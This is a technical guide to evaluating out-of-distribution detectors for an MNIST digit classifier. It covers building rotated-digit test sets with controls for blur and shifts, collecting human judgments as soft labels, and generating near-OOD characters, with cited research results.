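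The gap is partly due to how Ollikka and colleagues chose the pictures, since nearly half of the unusual poses had already fooled another network. On the rest, people were almost perfect and the best of the five classifiers scored 82%. The objects were also rotated in depth, which can hide the parts that identify them, whereas a digit rotated on the page keeps all its strokes. The researchers cite earlier work in which networks trained on rotated images handled rotations in the picture plane well but still failed on rotations in depth.

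They also tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. On the unusual poses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, close to what people scored with unlimited time, while GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%.

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) later asked people and vision-language models whether a rotated letter matched another letter or was its mirror image. People took longer and made somewhat more errors as the angle grew. The models' accuracy fell much further, especially beyond 75 degrees, and was lowest at the angles where people took longest (a correlation of −0.88). A model that could use software to crop and rotate the pictures was almost perfect.

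Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. For handwritten letters rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 39% of the true matches and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37%, although both rejected nearly all the false ones. For photographs rotated by quarter and half turns, they recognised 99% and 85% respectively. Models did better when the question was reworded to ask whether both pictures contained the same object.

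A model that fails to match two pictures may still be able to read each of them. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), many models could read text both upright and upside down, but their accuracy was close to zero when they were given only the upright version and had to predict how it would read after a half turn. Such models may contain the necessary information. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports that the internal features of several image networks can separate rotated text from mirrored text, and that the middle layers do this better than the last ones.

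Model answers therefore depend on which model is used, the kind of picture and the exact question. Before using a newer model as a rater, the tester would have to compare its answers with people's answers for the same rotated digits, which means collecting human answers anyway.

### Why people call an image odd

Asking people whether a picture looks unusual doesn't show what they found unusual about it. For *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images* (2015), Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues collected 1,001 strange pictures, partly by searching the web for phrases such as "weird living room". Four people explained in their own words what was wrong with the pictures, and the researchers condensed the explanations into 21 reasons. Sixty online workers then chose reasons from this list, with six workers judging each picture. They could tick several reasons, write in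 a new one, or say that the picture looked abnormal for a reason they couldn't name.

The researchers sorted the pictures into three groups based on similar answers. In the first, the scene or event was strange, which accounted for two of the 21 reasons. In the second, an object didn't fit its surroundings because of its size, location, pose or combination with the scene. The remaining 15 reasons concerned the object itself, such as a missing part, a strange material or a shape that people couldn't name. Pictures found by searching for weird things may not include every kind of oddness, but the study shows that a single rating can reflect many different complaints.

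An unusual pose is only one of the 21 reasons. Someone who rates a rotated 4 as odd may be reacting to its angle, to shaky handwriting, or to a stroke that the edge of the image has cut off. If the tester doesn't ask which, a detector that responds to cut-off strokes could appear to match people's judgments of rotation.

Strange pictures were also hard for classifiers. Five networks of the time misclassified 75% to 78% of them, compared with 31% to 39% of ordinary photographs. Human-judged and task-relevant novelty mostly occurred together in that collection, so it would be poorly suited to testing which of them a detector responds to. Rotated digits can separate the two, since the upside-down 4 may look strange to people without being a task-relevant change for a classifier trained on digits at every angle.

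### Collecting the judgments

The tester can get the answers from one short online task. Each trial shows a single digit and asks "Which digit do you see?", with buttons for 0 to 9 and "not a digit". The instructions should explain that "not a digit" also covers images people can't read. They shouldn't mention rotation, because people who expect it may start mentally rotating every 9 to check whether it was a 6. Participants should use a computer rather than a phone, which they could easily turn. Corballis and colleagues kept their students' heads upright with a chin rest.

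People need an eleventh button for images they can't read, because otherwise they have to guess. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), 400 people answered "What number is this image?" for artificial digits and could reply only with 0 to 9. With those choices, an unreadable shape and a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 can both produce split answers. Offering just two or three digits would also be a mistake, because the measured effect of the angle would depend on which digits the tester offered. *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* (1998) found that rotation did more harm when the wrong options looked similar to the right one.

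After choosing, participants rate how unusual the image looks as a handwritten digit, from 1 (ordinary) to 7 (very strange). Anyone who answers 4 or more then ticks a reason, such as "turned", "badly written", "part missing" or "blurred".

The images should appear in random order, with all angles mixed together. No participant should see the same handwritten original at more than one angle, because Jolicoeur's results suggest that people who have already seen it will find the next angle easier, so other participants should see the remaining angles. Participants should have no time limit, because the office's clerks have none and wouldn't make the errors that a 40-millisecond glimpse would cause.

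Some trials should show clean, upright digits that any attentive person can read. These catch trials identify people who are clicking at random, and excluding those people can remove a large part of the data. The experiment with artificial digits excluded 154 of its 400 participants this way, which left just under six answers per image. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), in which 30 people judged synthetic digits, used further checks. The researchers discarded any answer given in less than 100 milliseconds and showed 108 images a second time to see whether people repeated their answers. The tester should exclude people only for failing checks like these. Removing those who disagree with the majority about rotated digits would erase the disagreement the study is meant to measure.

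Response times are less useful in a task with many buttons. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) analyses 514,200 trials in which people classified CIFAR-10 photographs by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. People typically took one to two seconds, and may have spent about one second of that finding the label and moving the mouse. An effect of a few tens of milliseconds, like those in the naming experiments, would be hard to detect.

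Six raters per image, the number Saleh and colleagues used, are enough to find common reasons but too few to measure disagreement. If one person in ten would read an image differently from the rest, six raters will all agree 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and the image will look unambiguous. With twenty raters, this happens 12% of the time. The tester should report the spread of the oddness ratings as well as their mean, because a mean of 4 could come from twenty people who all chose 4 or from ten who chose 1 and ten who chose 7.

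### Turning answers into a target for the detector

The answers to "Which digit do you see?" give each image a soft label, which is the share of people who chose each option. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collects such labels for ordinary MNIST digits and for artificial blends of two digits, and uses them to add to the original labels without replacing them. If $q_k(x)$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ for image $x$, the label entropy is

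$$H(x) = -\sum_k q_k(x) \log_2 q_k(x)$$

where options that nobody chose add nothing. The entropy is 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit if people split evenly between two answers. With eleven options it can't exceed about 3.46 bits.

Suppose twenty people see a 4 lying on its side. Twelve call it a 4, four call it a 7 and four press "not a digit", so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy of their answers is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 1.37 bits. The table adds invented answers for four more images.

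| Image | Answers from 20 people | Entropy (bits) | Mean oddness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 upright | 20 × "4" | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4 turned by 90° | 12 × "4", 4 × "7", 4 × "not a digit" | 1.37 | 5.4 |
| 4 turned by 180° | 19 × "4", 1 × "not a digit" | 0.29 | 6.1 |
| 6 turned by 180° | 19 × "9", 1 × "6" | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| Letter A | 20 × "not a digit" | 0 | 6.6 |

A detector meant to follow human uncertainty should give higher scores to images with higher entropy. Of the three 4s, the one on its side should get the highest score and the upright one the lowest. A detector meant to follow oddness should give its highest score to the upside-down 4. If real answers resemble these, the first detector's scores should fall again after 90 degrees, while the second's should keep rising. The tester can then compare the detector's scores with both sets of human numbers.

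Entropy also gives a target for the upside-down 6, whatever its original label. Nineteen of the twenty people answered 9, so the entropy of their answers is low and a detector should give the image a low score.

The letter A shows why entropy can't be the only target. Everyone agreed that it wasn't a digit, so the entropy of their answers is zero, the same as for a perfect 4. The tester also needs the share of people who pressed "not a digit", and should require the detector to flag the image when that share is high.

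The tester can use these numbers to classify the upside-down 2s and 5s that the specification left open. If nearly everyone reads an upside-down 2 as a 2 and rates it as ordinary, it goes under "must not flag". If people's answers vary widely or most people press "not a digit", it goes under "must flag". The tester should choose the cut-offs before looking at any detector's scores, and should expect two 2s by different writers to end up in different rows.

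## Making a rotated-digit test set

The human raters and the detector should get the same image files, so the tester has to make the images first. Rotating a small image also blurs the strokes, and it can cut off their ends or shift the digit slightly. A detector that responds to these resampling artefacts can appear to respond to orientation, so the tester also needs matched control images with the same artefacts but no rotation.

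The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose source digits that the classifier did not train on, with the same number from each class.
2. Pad each digit with background pixels.
3. Rotate it about the centre of the padded image.
4. Resample it, which means computing the value of each new pixel from the old ones.
5. Mask everything outside a circle and crop the image to the size the classifier expects.
6. Save the angle, the class and the source image's number with the result.

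### Choosing and padding the digits

A tester should draw source digits equally from both halves of MNIST's test set, because different groups of people wrote them. Yadav and Bottou traced the images to their writers and found that high school students wrote the first 5,001, while 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the other 4,999, which are cleaner. A sample of the first 1,000 images would therefore contain only students' digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges mistakenly state in *The MNIST Database*, the page that distributes the digits, that the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000.

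If the classifier's developers have already used the MNIST test images to choose its settings, the tester can use 50,000 other digits that MNIST's makers prepared for the test set but never distributed. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed these digits. Their small network misread 1.08% of them, compared with 0.82% of the usual test digits, so the tester should compare rotated digits only with upright digits from the same source.

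The tester shouldn't discard digits that the classifier misclassifies when they are upright, because each classifier would then get a different test set. Recording the classifier's prediction for each upright digit is enough.

Padding the images keeps rotation from clipping the digits. Each MNIST digit fits in a 20-pixel square, whose corners are $10\sqrt{2}$, or about 14.1, pixels from its centre. Even if the square is centred in the 28-pixel image, the image's edge is only 14 pixels from the centre, so a stroke that ends in a corner can slightly cross the edge when the digit is rotated by 45 degrees. The overlap can be larger because MNIST centres each digit by its centre of mass, which may not be the centre of the square. If the square sits 2 pixels below the image's centre, its lower corners are $\sqrt{10^2 + 12^2}$, or about 15.6, pixels from that centre.

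A canvas of 40 by 40 pixels has room for a 28 by 28 image rotated to any angle. Rotation doesn't change how far a point is from the centre, so the tester can check each digit once, while it is upright. If a digit has ink more than 13 pixels from the centre, the tester leaves it out at every angle. The tester can then crop the remaining rotated images back to 28 by 28 pixels without cutting into the digits, with about a pixel to spare for blur. The tester should report how many digits of each class the check removes.

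The padding must have the same value as the digit's background. Many programs rescale MNIST pixels to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which changes the background from 0 to about −0.42. Padding with zeros after that step would put a visible frame around the digit, and the frame would rotate with it.

The size of the canvas can also affect how a classifier handles rotation. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, studied networks designed to give the same answer after any quarter turn. These networks shrink the image in stages by moving a small window across it in steps. If the last step doesn't end exactly at the edge, the network ignores a strip of pixels along one side, and once the image has turned it ignores a different part of the picture. The design works as intended only if every layer satisfies

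$$(i - k) \bmod s = 0$$

where $i$ is the width of the layer's input, $k$ the width of the window and $s$ the size of the step. On CIFAR-10, choosing an input size that met this condition raised accuracy, averaged over the four orientations, from 79% to 93%. A tester who compares two classifiers on canvases of different sizes may therefore be measuring the effect of the padding.

### The rotation map and interpolation

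To rotate an image counterclockwise by an angle $\theta$, a program goes through the pixels of the new image and works out where each one came from. For the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$, counting rows downward from the top, the source position is

$$x = c + (u-c)\cos\theta - (v-c)\sin\theta$$

$$y = c + (u-c)\sin\theta + (v-c)\cos\theta$$

where $(c, c)$ is the centre of the image. In a 28-pixel image, the columns run from 0 to 27, so $c = 13.5$.

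The source position usually falls between four old pixels. Bilinear interpolation averages the four and gives nearer ones more weight. If the position is a fraction $a$ of the way from column $i$ to the next column, and a fraction $b$ of the way from row $j$ to the next row, the new value is

$$I'(u,v) = (1-a)(1-b)\,I(i,j) + a(1-b)\,I(i+1,j) + (1-a)b\,I(i,j+1) + ab\,I(i+1,j+1)$$

For example, after a 5-degree turn, the new pixel in column 23 and row 14 takes its value from the point $x \approx 22.92$, $y \approx 14.83$ in the original image. The original pixel in column 23 and row 15 gets 76% of the weight, and the other three pixels around that point get 16%, 7% and 1%. If the first pixel has the full ink value of 255 and the other three are empty, the new pixel has a value of 194. Across the whole digit, this averaging softens the edges of the strokes.

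At 90 degrees, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so $x = 27 - v$ and $y = u$. Both are whole numbers, so every new pixel is an exact copy of an old one. Rotations of 180 and 270 degrees also copy pixels exactly. If the tester plots a detector's scores every 15 degrees, the images at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are sharp and all the others are blurred. A detector that responded only to blur would give low scores at those four angles and higher scores between them, and the tester could easily mistake this pattern for an effect of the digits' symmetry.

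Other interpolation methods produce different artifacts. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest original pixel, which keeps strokes sharp but makes their edges jagged. Edixhoven and colleagues found that this method affected their networks' performance, so they used bilinear interpolation. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, rotated MNIST digits with spline interpolation, which fits a smooth curve through more of the surrounding pixels. It usually blurs less than bilinear interpolation, but it can overshoot near sharp edges and leave faint ripples.

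MNIST images also contain a faint periodic pattern inside thick strokes, which Yadav and Bottou traced to a slight defect in the software that resized the digits. Interpolation would tend to smooth this pattern away, so a detector that is sensitive to fine pixel statistics might separate rotated digits from originals without using their orientation. A detector could also separate them by number format, because the original pixels are whole numbers and interpolated ones are fractions. The tester should therefore round all pixel values to whole numbers.

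Enlarging the images before rotating them can limit interpolation errors. *Harmformer* (2024), which describes a network designed to give the same answer at any angle, doubles the size of its inputs for this reason. Yadav and Bottou's work allows a cleaner method because it links each MNIST digit to its original scan of 128 by 128 pixels. A tester could rotate the scan and then shrink it, so that the interpolation happens at a much finer scale. The tester would have to use the upright digit's shrinking factor at every angle, because MNIST's own procedure scales each digit to fit the box and would make a rotated digit change size with its angle.

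### Controls for blur, position and corners

Testing each digit at 5, 95, 185 and 275 degrees separates the effect of orientation from the effect of blur. These angles are quarter turns apart, and a quarter turn only rearranges pixels, so the four images contain exactly the same pixel values. If a detector flags a 4 at 95 degrees but not at 5, the amount of blur can't be the reason.

Another control is to rotate a digit by 20 degrees and then back, which leaves it upright but blurred. This interpolates the image twice, whereas an ordinary rotation interpolates it only once, so the tester can make the rotated digit from two 20-degree turns, for a total of 40 degrees. Both digits then come from the same 20-degree image and differ only in the direction of the second turn. If both get equally high scores, the detector is responding to the blur.

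Rotation can also move a digit. Yadav and Bottou report that, because of a rounding error, the average centre of mass of MNIST digits is half a pixel away from the centre of the image. A half turn moves it to the opposite side of the centre, a shift of one pixel. Small shifts like this can matter, since training on correctly centred digits gave substantially worse results on the standard test set. Testing the detector on upright digits moved by one pixel controls for this.

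Rotating a square image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees pushes parts of it out of the frame and leaves empty triangles in the corners. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) fills these triangles with black pixels, and cites experiments in which such edges did not explain the classifiers' loss of accuracy. A detector could still respond to the edges, so Edixhoven and colleagues set everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image to zero. They applied this mask in both training and testing so that it would not be new to the network at test time.

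Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, 2022) applied a circular mask to rotated MNIST digits before measuring how networks responded to 45-degree rotations. A mask removes corner artefacts but not blur. In a network designed to make its internal features rotate with the image, the features followed the rotation less closely in deeper layers. They suspected this was because interpolation artefacts had built up.

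The mask makes little difference for plain MNIST digits because the empty corners already match the background. It is necessary when the same test includes photographs or noise.

### How each digit changes

Kvinge and colleagues also left out the digit 9, because its similarity to an upside-down 6 lowered the networks' accuracy. This makes sense for measuring accuracy but would spoil a test of detectors. If a classifier is trained on upright digits without any 9s, an upside-down 6 resembles none of its training classes, when it would otherwise look familiar. It is better to keep all ten digits and report the results for each separately.

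The office's specification already groups the digits by how they look after a half turn: 0, 1 and 8 look nearly the same; 6 and 9 turn into each other; 3, 4 and 7 look upside down; and how 2 and 5 look depends on the handwriting.

Nasiri and Bepler (2022) provide a rough measure of these symmetries in *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE*. They trained a model to infer how far digits had been rotated, without giving it the true angles. They then rotated each test digit 160 times by random angles and compared the model's estimates with the actual angles. The table shows the root-mean-square errors of their most accurate version.

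| Digit | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (degrees) | 18.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 14.7 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Some of the estimates for 0, 1 and 8 were off by about half a turn, and Nasiri and Bepler suspect symmetry is the cause. The next largest errors were for 2 and 5, which look the same upside down when written with straight strokes, as on a digital clock. The 6 and 9 had the smallest errors because neither looks like itself upside down. The order of the digits by error was somewhat different for less accurate versions of the model, so the exact order isn't very reliable.

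Bidart and Wong (2019) found in *Affine Variational Autoencoders* that a model can also learn the relationship between 6 and 9 without labels. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. Its loss is high when the reconstruction is poor or the list is unusual. Bidart and Wong's version searches for the rotation, scaling, shift or shear of the input that gives the lowest loss, and reverses that transformation after the reconstruction. It tries several starting points and refines the best to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

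When Bidart and Wong trained this model on digits at random angles, it gradually learned to align most digits of a class in the same direction, which left it with fewer shapes to encode. It aligned 1s in two directions, half a turn apart, and encoded 6s and 9s as half-turn rotations of each other. A detector that used this model's loss as its score would be unlikely to flag an upside-down 6.

However, an upside-down handwritten 6 is not identical to a 9. The *Harmformer* network gives nearly the same output for a digit at every angle, so if the two were identical, it would misclassify about half of all 6s and 9s. These make up about a fifth of MNIST, so its overall error rate would be around 10%. After training on upright digits only, *Harmformer* misclassified an average of 0.9% of randomly rotated ones. It must be using some difference besides orientation, perhaps that people tend to draw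 the tail of a 9 straighter than the tail of a 6. An upside-down 6 may therefore be an easily readable but slightly unusual 9, and a detector that scores it a little higher than upright 9s isn't necessarily wrong.

Averaging over all ten digits hides these differences. Edixhoven and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on upright digits and found that its overall accuracy rose again near 180 degrees. They attribute this to the 0s, 1s and 8s. Bidart and Wong saw the same pattern in an ordinary variational autoencoder, whose average loss peaked around 120 degrees and then fell. Neither result shows that the model does better on an upside-down 4 than on a 4 rotated by 120 degrees.

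The next table shows how misleading the average can be, with invented rates for a detector tested on equal numbers of each digit.

| Digits | Flagged at 90° | Flagged at 180° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% |
| 1, 6, 8, 9 | 90% | 5% |
| 2, 5 | 90% | 40% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 90% | 95% |
| All ten together | 85% | 39% |

The detector flags more of the 3s, 4s and 7s than before, and the office's specification requires it to flag these digits at 180 degrees. Its overall rate falls by more than half, but this doesn't mean that it has become less sensitive to rotation.

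### When a shifted digit is a fair comparison

Researchers often compare rotated digits with digits moved across the image, since moving a 4 changes many pixels but leaves it an upright 4. Whether the move is harmless depends on how they do it.

Kozyra and Reinert (*TASTE*, 2026) padded MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 64 by 64 pixels before both training and testing. This leaves 22 pixels on each side of a centred 20-pixel box, so a digit can move far without being cut off. Their convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, stayed accurate when digits moved but became less accurate when they rotated. A fully connected network would probably be less accurate on moved digits, because it has separate weights for each pixel position and would have learned only from centred digits.

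Ovadia and colleagues instead shifted digits cyclically, so that pixels leaving one side of the image re-entered on the other. An unpadded MNIST image has only about 4 pixels of space around the digit's box, so a larger shift can split the digit. If an 8 moves 14 pixels to the right, its right half appears at the left edge and looks like a 3, while its left half ends up at the right edge and looks like a mirrored 3. People may no longer read this as an 8. If a classifier's accuracy falls under cyclic shifts, it may be because the digits are broken rather than because they moved.

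Shifting by whole pixels requires no interpolation, so shifted digits are also sharper than rotated ones. To match the blur, the tester can rotate each digit and rotate it back before shifting it.

### Angles the classifier already knows

The training images determine which angles are new to a classifier. Engineers often add rotated copies of these images, a practice called augmentation. If they rotate the copies by up to 30 degrees, a 20-degree tilt is no longer new.

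Augmentation can make upright digits unusual. In one experiment, Edixhoven and colleagues rotated the training digits by angles from a normal distribution with a mean of 45 degrees and a standard deviation of 20. About 38% of these angles lie within 10 degrees of 45, and only about 4% lie within 10 degrees of upright. The ordinary convolutional network did much worse at angles missing from its training. For a detector built on this network, an upright 4 is statistically more unusual than one tilted 45 degrees, although people would find the tilted one more unusual.

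Some systems also straighten digits before classifying them. LeCun and colleagues describe deskewing, which finds the digit's most nearly vertical axis and shifts the rows of pixels sideways until that axis is vertical. It reduced the error rate of one simple classifier from 12.0% to 8.4%. Deskewing would partly undo a small rotation before the digit reached the detector. The tester should therefore find out which angles the training covered and whether the system straightens its inputs. If it does, the tester should rotate the digits before they are straightened.

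### A complete example

The office's classifier was trained on upright digits of 28 by 28 pixels, without augmentation. The tester picks 2,000 source digits that pass the 13-pixel check, 200 per class, half written by students and half by Census Bureau employees.

The tester pads each digit image to 40 by 40 pixels and uses bilinear interpolation to make ten versions of it, at 0, 5, 10, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 80 and 85 degrees. Rotating these versions by exact quarter turns gives 40 angles around the full circle. They include every multiple of 15 degrees, and every clockwise angle has a counterclockwise counterpart. The tester then masks and crops the images. The set contains 200 images of each digit at each angle, or 80,000 images. With 200 images, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a flagging rate near 5% and about 7 points for one near 50%.

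The controls add another 20,000 images.

| Control | Images | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Turned by 5°, 15°, 30° or 45° and back | 8,000 | Shows the effect of blur on an upright digit |
| Turned twice by 5°, 15°, 30° or 45°, ending at 10°, 30°, 60° or 90° | 8,000 | Shows the effect of rotation with the same blur |
| Upright, moved by one pixel | 2,000 | Shows the effect of a small shift |
| Upright, from 2,000 other source digits | 2,000 | Sets the detector's threshold |

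Digits rotated 90 degrees in two 45-degree turns have the same orientation as the exact quarter turns in the main set, so any difference in their scores comes from blur. The set has no large translations, because a 28-pixel image has no room for them. Testing them would require a classifier trained on padded digits.

People can't rate 100,000 images, so they rate a subset of 1,000, made from 20 source digits per class at 0, 10, 45, 90 and 180 degrees. With 20 answers per image, the study collects 20,000 answers. No participant should see the same source digit at two angles, so each can rate at most 200 images, and the study needs at least 100 participants.

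For each file, the tester saves the source image's number, the writer's group, the class, the final angle, and the sequence of turns and shifts that produced it. The class is always the digit the writer meant, so the participants' answers go in a separate column.

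## Making inputs whose meaning changes while their appearance stays close

Rotating a digit changes how it looks but usually not which digit it is. A detector could therefore react strongly to rotated digits just because they look unfamiliar. To find out whether it responds to meaning, the tester also needs images of new characters in familiar handwriting.

### Four combinations of identity and appearance

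Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort test images by whether they look like the training images and whether they show the same kinds of thing. They call an image "shifted" if it looks different but belongs to a known class, "near OOD" if it looks similar but belongs to no training class, and "far OOD" if it differs in both ways. For a classifier that learned from upright MNIST digits, the four combinations are:

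| | Familiar appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Known digit | An upright 4 from the test set (ID) | A 4 turned by 40° (shifted) |
| New character | A letter A in MNIST-style handwriting (near OOD) | The same letter A turned by 40°, or a picture of a shoe (far OOD) |

A new character here means one outside the ten classes, so an upside-down 6 stays in the top row.

The next table shows why the tester needs all four cells, with invented flagging rates for two detectors.

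| Image | Detector 1 flags | Detector 2 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 4, upright | 5% | 5% |
| 4, turned by 40° | 80% | 10% |
| Letter A, upright | 10% | 80% |
| Letter A, turned by 40° | 85% | 85% |

The usual comparison between two datasets is like a test with only the first and last rows, where the detectors look identical. They differ in the middle rows. Turning the character raises Detector 1's rate by 75 percentage points, while replacing the 4 with an A raises it by only 5. For Detector 2, the increases are 5 and 75 points, respectively.

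*COOkeD* (2025) defines shifted images as in-distribution, so most of Detector 1's alarms on turned 4s would be false alarms under its definitions. The office's specification allows either response to a 4 at 40 degrees, but Detector 1 still fails the specification because it misses 90% of the upright letters.

### Holding out a digit

The easiest way to fill the near-OOD cell is to hold out one of the ten digits during training, as Ahmed and Courville recommend, so that the new character comes from the same source as the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) also makes near-OOD sets by excluding classes within a dataset, for example by separating healthy from pathological images, and it makes far-OOD sets from other datasets.

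A held-out digit can still differ from the other digits in simple visual features. A 1 has less ink than most other digits, so a detector could flag held-out 1s by responding to the amount of ink. Some held-out digits also resemble the remaining ones. For example, a hastily written 9 can look like a 4, so a low out-of-distribution score for it may be reasonable.

The design also interferes with rotation tests. When 9 is the held-out digit, 6s rotated by 180 degrees look like 9s and move to the bottom row of the table, so the tester should leave them out.

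A bigger limitation is that the office's classifier has already learned all ten digits. Retraining it on nine produces a network with different features. The result therefore describes how well a scoring method works on networks trained on nine digits, and the detector the office uses may behave differently.

### Letters and invented characters

With letters, the tester can keep the office's classifier. The letters should come from similar writers and go through the same scanning, scaling and centring as the digits. EMNIST is a better source than notMNIST, whose letters come from typefaces and so differ from the digits in appearance as well as identity. EMNIST's handwritten letters come from the same US government archive as MNIST's digits, although they were resized differently. EMNIST also contains digits resized the same way as its letters, which can serve as matched controls.

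The tester should avoid letters that look like digits, such as I, O, S, Z and B. Letters such as A, K, M and R are safer, but scaling a wide M to fit MNIST's 20-pixel box makes it shorter than most digits.

Invented characters don't resemble letters that people already know. The tester can design symbols from the strokes of digits, such as the top of a 7 joined to the crossbar of a 4, and ask people to copy them by hand. People may draw unfamiliar symbols more slowly and evenly than digits, which would change how the lines look. They should therefore practise the symbols first, and also write ordinary digits in the same session for comparison.

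Software can change a digit's appearance gradually. One tool studied in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) represents a digit as curves and moves the points that define them. Its makers wanted small changes that confuse a classifier without changing the digit, but a tester could keep moving the points until people no longer recognise a digit. Redrawing a digit as curves slightly alters its strokes, so the control images should be digits that the same software has redrawn without moving any points.

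### Steering a generative model

Mukhoti and colleagues generate near-OOD and shifted images automatically, using generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. As the two train against each other, the generator's images come to resemble the training set. To get near-OOD images, the researchers add two terms to the quantity that the generator learns to minimise:

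$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{near}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_p\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, G(z)) - \lambda_s\,\mathrm{MI}(G(z))$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $G(z)$ is a generated one, and $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ set the weight of each term. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their features inside a pretrained image network. The LPIPS term keeps the generated image looking similar to the training images.

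MI stands for mutual information. It is the ensemble disagreement score from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divided by the number of networks, $M$, and it also equals a difference between entropies:

$$\mathrm{MI}(x) = H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p_m(x)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a prediction and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Suppose one network is certain that an image shows a 4, and another is certain that it shows a 9. Their average prediction is half 4 and half 9, with an entropy of 0.69 in natural logarithms. Each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the MI is 0.69. If both networks had instead given 4 and 9 equal probabilities, the MI would be zero. Mukhoti and colleagues treat high MI as a sign that the image belongs to no training class, and subtracting it rewards the generator for such images.

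To get shifted images, they reverse both signs and use Pix2Pix, a GAN that alters an existing image. The generator then learns to change the image's appearance while keeping the classifiers in agreement.

For MNIST, the researchers used four classifiers of different designs. They trained near-OOD generators with values of $\lambda_s$ from 0.5 to 3 and kept only images with an MI between 0.1 and 0.5. The lower limit removes images too similar to ordinary digits, and the upper limit removes those too different from them.

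This filter makes the test partly circular because it uses one detector's score to help choose the images for testing other detectors. The upper limit also makes the test harder by removing the images that cause the most disagreement. When Mukhoti and colleagues tested ensembles, they scored images by the entropy of the average prediction, which is the first term of MI.

### How good the generated images were

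The researchers first classified their CIFAR-10 images with six networks separate from those used to train the generators. The predictions broadly matched the original labels for shifted images but were mostly wrong for near-OOD images. They then compared appearance using FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images in a network's feature space. The near-OOD images were much closer to CIFAR-10 than house numbers were, and slightly closer than CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 other classes. The shifted images were far from CIFAR-10, though images with some standard corruptions were further away.

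Both checks rely on neural networks, and another of the paper's results gives reason to doubt the shifted images. An earlier version, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), reports calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. On shifted CIFAR-10, this gap was 50 to 56 percentage points, depending on the network. If the networks were overconfident throughout, as they were on shifted ImageNet pictures, they must have misclassified roughly half the images or more. Human labels would be needed to tell whether people can still recognise those images or the generator destroyed what they showed.

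Another problem is that the near-OOD ImageNet pictures are unrecognisable, because they contain patches of the original object in an odd order. Mukhoti and colleagues reasonably argue that an OOD image doesn't need to show a real object, but a detector that flags scrambled strokes may still miss a clearly written letter A. The tester should therefore count unreadable shapes separately from new characters.

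### Results on digits and photographs

In most comparisons, the near-OOD images were much harder to detect than the usual OOD sets. The table gives AUROCs from the two versions of the paper. ViT-L/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and ImageNet-O is a collection of photographs from outside the standard ImageNet classes.

| Training set | Network and score | Usual OOD set | Near-OOD images |
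|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet, softmax | Fashion-MNIST: 0.99 | 0.64 |
| MNIST | ResNet-18, softmax | Fashion-MNIST: 0.99 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, softmax | CIFAR-100: 0.87 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100: 0.99 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, softmax | CIFAR-10: 0.78 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/16, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10: 0.95 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, softmax | ImageNet-O: 0.53 | 0.53 |
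| ImageNet | ViT-L/16, softmax | ImageNet-O: 0.91 | 0.83 |

The MNIST rows show that a near-perfect score on Fashion-MNIST is a poor guide to how well a detector handles new shapes in a familiar style. But the AUROC of 0.64 could mean either that the detector misses new characters or that some of the generated images may still be readable digits, which it is right to accept.

The pattern on ImageNet is less consistent. Mukhoti and colleagues write that detectors did worse on their near-OOD images than on every other OOD set except Species, a collection of photographs of living things. But for the two convolutional networks, the softmax score did slightly better on those images than on ImageNet-O. All four AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.56, which is barely better than guessing.

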